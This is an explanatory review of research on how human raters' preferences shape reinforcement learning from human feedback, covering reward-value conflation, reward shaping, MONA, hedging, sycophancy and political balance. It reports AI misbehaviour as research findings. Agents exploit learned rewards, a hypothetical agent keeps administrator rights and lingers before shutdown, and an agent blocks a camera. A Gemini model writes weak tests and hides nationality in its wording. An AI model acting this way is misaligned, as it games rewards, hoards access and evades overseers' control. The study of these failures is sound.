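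Even so, the study offers an explanation of caution that doesn't require raters to prefer keeping options open. A bad driver benefits more from room for error, so raters who think poorly of the agent are right to want more of it, unless they underestimate the agent. If the agent improves faster than their opinion of it, they could reward more caution than it needs, and the excess would look like a bias in favour of keeping options open.

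Dandekar and colleagues used simulated raters to estimate how much such mistakes hurt the performance of an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. An agent with perfect control earned 7.9 on average when the rater knew this, and 3.5 when the rater assumed that half of its moves would be random. When half of its moves really were random, the agent lost 7.4 with a rater who knew this and 8.5 with a rater who assumed perfect control. But accurate beliefs were not always best, since an agent with 10% random moves did better when the rater assumed that it made none.

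### Changing what raters are asked

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reused the delivery-van task to test whether they could move raters towards partial return or towards regret. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they showed raters each clip's partial return or its regret without telling them to use the number. In another, they taught raters to calculate one of the two and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

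The table shows the share of choices that matched the rule in the first two experiments and in a follow-up where people learned the rule with the van and then rated clips of a spaceship in a different game.

| Method used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Rule | Choices matching the rule without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
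| Number on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Teaching people to use regret had no effect in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these subjects found it harder to concentrate, and felt less able to calculate the measure they were taught, than subjects who learned partial return. But untaught raters in that game already matched regret 73% of the time, so teaching had little room to improve the match.

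Changing the question had less effect. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making made no reliable difference, and again made none in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. In that version, the researchers also tried a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved people towards judging the quality of the decision instead.

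The teaching and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and their statistical tests treat each person's roughly 50 ratings as independent, which makes the results seem more certain than they are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded data from 19 of the 49 people in the main teaching experiment and 33 of the 60 in the main question experiment, who had failed comprehension or attention checks.

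In all three comparisons in the table, the choices of people who received no special treatment matched regret more often than partial return, as Knox and colleagues had found. When the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned for the van, those taught regret gave an average of 6.3 out of 7, and those taught partial return gave 4.2. Thinking ahead seems to come naturally to raters, but a developer can suppress much of it. A developer who found that raters overvalued open options could ask them to judge only immediate outcomes, though this would also discard their sensible reasons for thinking ahead.

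### Preferences made up on the spot

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Research on opinion surveys since the 1960s has found that people answer questions they have no view on, or form a view from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in two public rating datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which some people had scored the same or a similar item more than once on a 100-point scale.

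In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points, and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 did. Some of the PluriHarms pairs were for prompts that differed in meaning, but 16.7% of the pairs for prompts with the same meaning were still more than 30 points apart. One PRISM rater gave a simple exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In another case, a user asked whether Kanye was a good role model, and the AI gave a neutral reply. The same rater scored that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. With only the first score, a researcher might have concluded that this person liked noncommittal answers.

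Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no real view in 25 cases, had made one up on the spot in 14, had misread the task in four, and had a real but unsettled opinion in one. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' reading of each case. About 80% of the PRISM pairs were less than 15 points apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

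Inconsistent raters can still change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

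A mild leaning towards caution is therefore hard to interpret. Raters would choose the more cautious answer 55 times in 100 if one in ten always wanted caution and the rest chose at random. Random choices make a real preference look weaker but can't create the appearance of one. A consistent cue can create that appearance, for example if the cautious answer usually comes first on the screen or has the tidier layout.

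To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show the same raters the same pairs again, with the order reversed and the wording changed, and check whether they still preferred the flexible answer. This objection applies more to open-ended requests than to the delivery task. The delivery task's payoffs make some clips better than others regardless of how the rater feels, but a rater judging answers to an open-ended request has no payoffs to consult and must decide while reading how much the flexibility is worth.

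## When does rewarding a means teach a system to treat it as an end?

Suppose Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a problem with learning from choices. Raters who consider where a clip leaves the agent, as the subjects in the delivery-van experiment did, judge means as well as ends. If the reward model treats both as reward, a system trained on it may pursue the means for their own sake, even if every rater judged correctly.

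### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues call this mixture conflation. They consider an agent that acts for ever and tries to maximise its average reward per step. Total future reward is usually infinite in that setting, so they define the value of a state, V*, as how much more or less the agent will collect from there than if it earned the best long-run average at every step. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* if, in every state,

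c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

Here c is any positive number, k is any number, and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. When β is 1, the learned reward is simply the value function. The formula allows for c and k because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best for an agent that never stops. (It can in a task that ends, such as a delivery.)

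Their example has three states. In the common state the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to a middle state, the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent straight back to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.02, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one in the goal state. It earns 19 every 52 steps, or about 0.37 a step, which is the best possible result. The worst is to stay in the middle state and lose 1 at every step. Now suppose the learned reward is wrong only about the middle state, giving it +1 instead of −1.

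| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay in the middle state forever, which is the worst it can do by the true reward. This result depends on the length of the wait. A full round yields a learned reward of 21 and takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average, while staying yields 1 per step. Staying is therefore better when a round averages more than 21 steps, or when ε is below 1/19. If ε were 0.1, a round would average 12 steps and yield 1.75 per step, and the same faulty reward would produce the intended behaviour.

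Slightly conflating value with reward is enough to cause this error. The middle state's value is about 18.3 higher than the common state's, because an agent that gets there has finished the long wait. A mixture of about 10% value and 90% reward gives the middle state its +1, and the agent's choice already flips at about 7% value. Even with a small weight, value changes the score a lot because it is large.

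The trap also requires a patient agent. With the same learned reward, an agent that discounted future rewards by 3% a step would stay in the middle, but one that discounted them by 4% would move on to the goal state.

### What the theorems require

Marklund and colleagues prove three results. Theorem 1 states that in this three-state world, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises the learned reward earns an average of −1, the worst possible, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses an ε below a third of the degree of conflation and an M above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a degree of 10%, ε must be below about 0.033 and M above 900 for the proof to apply, but the worked example shows that the failure can begin at much less extreme values.

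Theorem 2 describes how reward learning could produce conflation. It assumes that raters judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value of the state where the clip ends, while developers fit the reward model as if raters used partial return alone. Each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, so the reward of that state cancels out and the raters' choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The reward model has no separate term for value, so it fits the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

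Theorem 3 combines the two. In the three-state world, a reward learned in this way leads to the worst outcome for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). When ε is 0.02, this threshold is only about 1.02. So when conflation is complete, the goal doesn't have to be especially valuable or hard to revisit.

Raters usually see clips longer than one move, so the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, and they have not proved a general version of Theorem 1. They expect similar failures where an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit states that have high value and little reward of their own. Much ordinary work has this structure. For example, an agent can finish a report only once but can keep gathering material for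 it indefinitely.

### An illustration with access rights

The middle state could stand for holding access or resources, as in the following example, which is not from Marklund and colleagues. Suppose the common state is waiting for a job on a company's server, the middle state is holding the administrator rights that the job requires, and the goal state is finishing the job and handing the rights back. Holding the rights is slightly undesirable because someone could misuse them. Raters who see the agent obtain the rights correctly approve, because the job is now nearly done. If the reward model learns that having the rights is good in itself, and new jobs are rare, the agent scores best by keeping the rights and leaving the job unfinished.

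The raters in this example value access rights only as much as those rights help with the job. So human feedback could teach an agent to keep access even if raters have no bias towards keeping options open.

If jobs arrived often, finishing them would earn more reward than holding on to the rights. If the agent could finish a job without giving up the rights, it would do the work and keep the rights between jobs. That is less harmful, but the agent would still have more access than it needs. The argument also applies to anything that raters see as progress, including a half-written report. An agent would acquire a general drive for access only if the same thing happened across many tasks. That is more plausible for access than for half-written reports, because access is useful in more tasks.

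### The top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues take their main practical example from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert's recorded play and from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

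Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three games, including these two, the learned reward then rose while the game score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, new labels could lower the reward for a loophole soon after the agent began to use it.

The ladder looks like the middle state, but it is weak evidence that human foresight causes the problem. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that preferred whichever clip earned more in the game, regardless of the agent's prospects afterward. The frozen reward models had probably learned from this program, because they were the best of several runs and the human raters' reward models apparently came from single runs. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was imprecise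 about when points arrived, which agents could exploit. If so, the confusion of means and ends arose in the reward model and not from the raters.

The runs with real people are more relevant, although there were few of them. The researchers told the contractors who rated the clips to judge only the outcome they could see, but the contractors still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

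In Montezuma's Revenge, the human raters penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The raters were in effect rewarding it for staying alive, which is the closest the study comes to rewarding an agent for keeping its options open. Labelling errors explain part of the poor result, since the researchers found error rates of 5% to 10% among human raters and this game was unusually sensitive to them.

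### Tasks that end when they succeed

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for increasingly long periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might reward each short success. Cured patients leave therapy, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the easy early exercises than by curing patients.

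They also offer an argument about shutdown that doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and raters approve of the steps towards it. If the learned reward function rewards the agent for being nearly shut down, the agent may stay in that position, because actually shutting down would end the rewards.

This is a thought experiment, and it requires an agent that can linger just before the end or repeat the last few steps. The expected behavior also differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent stays on to pursue some other goal and so has no reason to begin shutting down. An agent with this fault would begin readily but fail to finish.

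### Rewarding progress safely

Rewarding progress toward a goal can teach a system to treat progress as an end, though it does not always do so. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination forever, because riding away was not penalized enough to cancel the reward for riding closer.

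Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward for each move:

bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

If the discount factor γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full, moving away loses as much bonus as moving closer gains, and returning to the starting point adds nothing overall. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the developer chooses. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy score best unless the developer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of this technique, called reward shaping, to bonuses that were not based on potentials.

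In the three-state example, suppose each state's potential is its value. The agent earns a bonus of 18.3 for entering the middle state and another 1.4 for moving on to the goal state, then loses the sum of the two if it goes back to the common state. Staying in the middle state earns no bonus, so the agent loses 1 per step there and has an incentive to move on. Rewarding the agent only for increasing value avoids the trap, which appears when the agent is rewarded repeatedly for being in a valuable state.

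### When raters judge by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about ratings based on regret, the shortfall from perfect behaviour. If developers fit the usual reward model to such ratings, it learns an approximation of each action's optimal advantage:

advantage = value of taking the action and then acting perfectly − state value before the action

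The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. If an agent treats the exact advantages as its reward, the best total it can get is 0, and it gets this only by choosing a best action every time. Its best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. In the three-state example, staying in the middle state has an advantage of about −1.4, so the agent moves on.

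This result seems to contradict Theorem 2 because the two assume different reward models. Regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices when raters compare two moves from the same state and chance plays no part, since the starting value is the same for both moves and cancels out. But Marklund and colleagues' reward model scores the state the agent is in, while Knox and colleagues' scores an action taken in a state. A score for having administrator rights rewards the agent at every step, whereas a score for requesting rights that the job needs rewards the request and can be zero or negative for asking again. The reward models in the Atari study took only the game screen as input, not the agent's actions, so they were of the riskier kind that scores states.

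A learned advantage also contains errors. As with rewards learned from partial return, comparing clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every score. In the delivery-van task, driving one move away from the destination along ordinary road has an advantage of −2, and driving back has an advantage of 0. If every score is too high by 1.1, this detour scores 0.2 instead of −2, and the van can repeat it forever without delivering anything. If every score is too low by 20, ending the trip quickly matters more than how it ends, so a van eight moves from its destination would score better by hitting a sheep on the next square.

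Knox and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by looking at the loop (a path that returns to where it started) with the highest total reward. The agent that treated advantage as reward avoided ending the task when that total was positive and headed for an ending when it was negative.

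Including clips that continue after the task is over, with zero reward, reduced the error but did not remove it. Knox and colleagues call the remaining bias arbitrary because it can favour either continuing or stopping. An agent that never finishes keeps its options open, but the same kind of error would make other agents hurry to the end, so it is a poor explanation for a consistent drive to keep going.

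### Single answers and long tasks

The danger is smaller when developers train a chat model on one answer at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and Llama 2, among others, trained their models as if nothing came after each reply, although conversations usually continue. This is the right approach if raters judge by regret, because the highest-scoring reply is then the one that leaves the conversation in the best position given where it started, and the policy can't collect the same reward again at a later step.

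The three-state example works the same way. With complete conflation, the learned rewards are about 0 for the common state, 18.3 for the middle state and 19.6 for the goal state. An agent that plans for the long run stays in the middle, collecting 18.3 at every step, instead of moving on to the goal. An agent that considers only the next state acts optimally under the same rewards. It moves from the common state to the middle and then to the goal, because each state has a higher reward than the last.

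A policy trained on single replies can still learn bad habits. If the reward model gives high scores to clarifying questions whether or not they are needed, the policy may ask one in every reply. But each unnecessary question is an error within a single reply, so a rater who sees that reply and the conversation before it has a fair chance of noticing.

When developers add up the scores over many turns, a system can score more by delaying its answer. Suppose that a complete answer scores 1 and ends the conversation, while a promising step towards an answer scores 0.8. A policy trained on single replies gives the complete answer. A policy trained on the total does better with ten promising steps, which score 8. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to delay finishing, especially if it can repeat preparatory steps such as gathering information or requesting permissions.

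A long task is much safer if the agent receives a single score at the end, for example from a program that checks whether the finished software works. The agent can't collect that score twice, although a rater might still reward it for finishing with spare access. The risk is greatest when a learned reward model scores the agent at every step of a task whose length the agent controls.

### Separating goals from beliefs

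One remedy is to model reward and value separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, fit two functions to the raters' choices at the same time, one for the reward of each state or action and one for how promising the rater thinks the clip's final state is. The model predicts choices from the sum, called the bootstrapped return, but developers train the policy on the reward alone. For example, someone comparing clips of chess games will often choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen. A standard reward model may learn from this that capturing queens is good in itself, whereas this method can attribute the choice to the rater's expectation of a win and keep winning as the only reward.

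The method can separate reward from expectations because expectations matter only for the state where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, expectations cancel out and the choice depends on reward alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair of functions fits all of a person's preferences between clips, the reward function expresses the person's actual goals, even if the person has false beliefs about what will happen next. The proof assumes that some reward function can describe those goals and that the person judges each clip by the future they imagine following it. It also assumes that the effect of where that future begins eventually fades.

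The method was tested on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the robot could not pass through walls. The other believed it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The raters made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices between three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

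That is about eight times as many choices as the delivery-van study analysed, for a world with only 25 squares. Learning became much slower when the researchers made the raters' expectations larger relative to the reward, though comparing clips with the same final state helped. This is a serious drawback because conflation does the most damage when value is large compared with reward, as in the middle state. Marklund and colleagues later cautioned that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that a small amount of remaining conflation can be enough to cause the failure.

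The method also works if raters look only at what happened in the clip, since it can then learn that their expectations have no effect. If raters judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, the method can fail, and so can the standard approach and an approach built on regret.

The method would correct a bias in favour of open options if raters have it because they overestimate how useful some spare access will be. That is a mistaken expectation, which developers would discard along with the raters' other expectations. But if raters simply like to see an agent with many options, they have a different goal, and the method would preserve it.

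### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

The other remedy leaves value in the reward but makes the agent short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward for its current action plus an overseer's approval of that action, which reflects how useful the overseer expects it to be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees how each step is useful. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

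The test closest to the three-state example is a grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. An agent trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera with a box, which kept the episode going, and then pushed both boxes into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent did not do this. The further ahead the researchers let the agent plan, the more likely it was to block the camera.

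Farquhar and colleagues also trained versions of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

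In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model did not do this, and it performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

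These results show that short-sighted training can prevent a language model from using one step to set up a reward in the next. But two steps are far fewer than hours of work on a server would involve, and neither language task gave the model access or resources it could keep.

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward, and it is unlikely to learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. MONA also does nothing about faults within a single step, such as flattering the user. The overseer must base approval on a prediction, not on what happened. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model later made, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. In early 2025 they advised developers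 not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first.

MONA would also pass on the overseers' biases. If overseers approved whenever an agent acquired access it didn't need, even a short-sighted agent would learn to acquire it. The method can stop an agent from repeatedly collecting the same reward for a means, but it can't help if people value the means too highly.

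## Do people prefer answers that commit or answers that leave the matter open?

Chat offers the most evidence on whether people value open options too highly, because researchers have large collections of human choices between written answers. An open answer usually leaves the reader to decide something, such as whether to trust a fact, leave a partner or support a policy. If raters overvalue openness, they should favour open answers even when a definite one would serve the reader better, but on factual questions they tend to favour definite answers even when an open one would be better.

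### Questions with a right answer

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) recruited people online to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and much more than factual mistakes did.

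To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The last column of the table shows how much lower the share of answers with factual errors was by the raters' count than by the researchers'.

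| Tone | Average quality score | Shortfall in factual errors found by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.95 | 5.3 points |
| Ordinary | 3.75 | 16.2 points |
| Assertive | 3.84 | 22.3 points |

Raters missed more errors when the answer sounded confident. They even thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer.

The low quality score for caution is harder to interpret because the hidden instruction also told the models to act as if they didn't know the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one model responded to a request for a sloe gin recipe by offering to explain ordinary gin. Raters may have marked down such answers for failing to provide what was asked, rather than for being cautious. The missed errors are better evidence of a bias because the researchers left refusals out of that comparison. Hosking and colleagues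 also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score, but they note that an answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. They searched the texts for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, while certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with certainty. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with certainty.

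Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against doubt but none in favour of certainty. Hosking and colleagues' scores fit this, since caution lowered an answer's score by 0.8 points and assertiveness raised it by only 0.09. But the effect in the datasets is small. About 53% of texts that expressed doubt lost their comparison, as did about 52% of those that stressed certainty. One of the four datasets also appears from its title to be synthetic, and the researchers did not check whether the doubtful answers were wrong more often, which would have given raters a good reason to reject them.

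### What a hedge is worth

Hedging a factual answer leaves the reader the option of looking it up instead of relying on it. Zhou and colleagues measured how well people use that option in a game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent called Marvin answered each question, and the player either relied on the answer or chose to look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look the answer up scored zero.

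Marvin was wrong half the time, so a player who always relied on it would end up with no points. In one version, Marvin sounded certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. A player who followed these cues perfectly would earn 25 points in 50 rounds. Actual players made the right decision 97% of the time.

In another version, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. When Marvin instead sounded doubtful about five right answers, players made the right decision 66% of the time at first and 98% afterwards. False confidence hurt later decisions more than needless hedging did. However, each version had only 25 players, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-performing fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

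Before the main game, another 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. So people read an answer with no hedge as confident, and a rater who prefers plain statements in effect rewards confidence whether or not it is justified.

People can benefit from a hedged answer without liking it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model answered search questions. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), users gave more accurate answers themselves, but were less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. This suggests that on factual questions people may undervalue answers that leave the matter open, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires.

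### Does the pattern still hold?

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and hedging may mean something different to people who now use AI every day. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A language model labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared these labels with the votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the winner.

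Sounding more confident scored 0.10, an avoidant tone −0.07, and admitting limits or uncertainty −0.05. These scores are small partly because the measure multiplies how reliably the votes follow a trait by how often the two answers differ in it. If only a quarter of pairs differed in how much uncertainty they admitted, a score of −0.05 would mean that the more uncertain answer won 40% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% if every pair differed.

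The votes date from the summer of 2024. A more recent report, *The State of HUMAINE*, comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. By June 2026, nearly 24,000 people in Britain and the United States had talked to pairs of anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and had cast about 50,000 votes with a clear winner. Answers whose confidence better matched their grounds were slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. If two answers were otherwise even, one that was better in this respect by one standard deviation would win about 48% of the time. One that was better by the same amount at achieving the user's goal would win about 56% of the time.

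So the dislike of hedging seems to have lasted, but it is weak, and people care more about whether an answer helps them. Both analyses relied on an AI to judge which answer was more confident or better calibrated. They also cover all kinds of conversations, and people may want a different kind of answer when they ask about their marriage.

### Personal advice

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, count replies as flattery when they go too far in protecting the user's self-image. Their test, ELEPHANT, checks for several such habits, two of which relate to commitment. Indirect language means hedging, or offering suggestions instead of instructions. Indirect action means recommending something that leaves the user's situation unchanged, such as taking deep breaths when the user should leave a harmful relationship.

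Direct wording is easy to confuse with advice to take a decisive step. "You might want to hand in your notice this week" suggests a decisive step in indirect language, while "Take time to reflect on your career" is a direct instruction that changes nothing.

Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and had the language model GPT-4o score the preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies used indirect language significantly more often, but the two groups did not differ in how often they suggested indirect action. Raters apparently liked tentative wording such as "you might consider" but had no particular preference for advice that avoided the problem.

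The evidence is modest. Preferred replies also offered more emotional reassurance, and people tend to speak gently when they are being kind, so the raters may have been rewarding the kindness rather than the gentle wording. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test of flattery, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth against a reply, which lets coldly written answers pass. The preferences for 99 of the requests came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which used labels from GPT-4 rather than people.

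Two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM and found that its raters generally favoured confident answers and polite ones. The two results are compatible if people who ask for advice want a confident recommendation tactfully phrased as a suggestion.

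Even if raters reward indirect language, their ratings may not be why models use so much of it. The models Cheng and colleagues tested used it in 87% of replies to personal questions, compared with 20% for human advisers. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models and found that they scored about as high on ELEPHANT before preference training as after it.

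Prolific suggests that when two answers are about equally good, people may favour the one that commits to a recommendation. Its researchers could predict no more than 66% of votes from the conversations, and they proposed this preference as one of the things their measurements had missed. To find missing features, they had a language model explain votes after seeing the results, and it suggested committing to a recommendation as one feature. When they scored the new features again without revealing the winners, the predictions became 1.4 points less accurate. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had seen the results. A preference for commitment in close contests therefore remains a plausible guess.

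A better test would give people two equally warm, long and well-informed replies, one that recommends a course of action and one that sets out the considerations on each side. Researchers have run a similar test, but on political questions.

### Contested political questions

A model cannot settle whether abortion should be legal by knowing more. An answer that presents both sides without choosing one is still a hedge, but it does not have to express doubt about any facts, and it does not withhold a correct answer.

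In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 such issues. Each person stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

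| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Presents both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People most approved of answers that took their own side, but their approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were not two sides to consider.

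If a developer pools ratings from equal numbers of raters on each side, either one-sided answer averages about 0.61 and the balanced one 0.685, so the balanced answer ranks first even though neither group likes it best. Pairwise comparisons would probably favour it too. Opponents of a one-sided answer much prefer the balanced one and should choose it reliably, while supporters prefer the one-sided answer only slightly and should choose it less consistently.

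Data pooled across raters can show a preference for noncommittal answers even when few raters have it. Pooling would favour such answers less if most raters were on the same side. The result reflects how much raters disagree, and is not evidence that they value keeping options open for its own sake.

Some participants liked the balance itself. People who rated a balanced answer highly praised its even-handedness and respectful tone more often than people who rated a model's ordinary answer highly. Balanced answers received very low ratings 4% of the time, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. But one participant praised an ordinary answer on gun control for stating its position immediately and without sugar-coating it.

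### Do users want to be left free to decide?

A balanced answer leaves the decision to the reader, but many people turn to an assistant because they want help deciding. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an assistant might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. They used the language model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025.

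Their categories include conversations in which the user hands over moral judgements and ones in which the user hands over personal decisions. In some, the assistant called a user's partner "toxic" and said the user must leave. In others, it wrote every message in a courtship and told the user how many hours to wait before sending the next. At the harmless end of their scale, the assistant helps users work out their own values and offers several perspectives.

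Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

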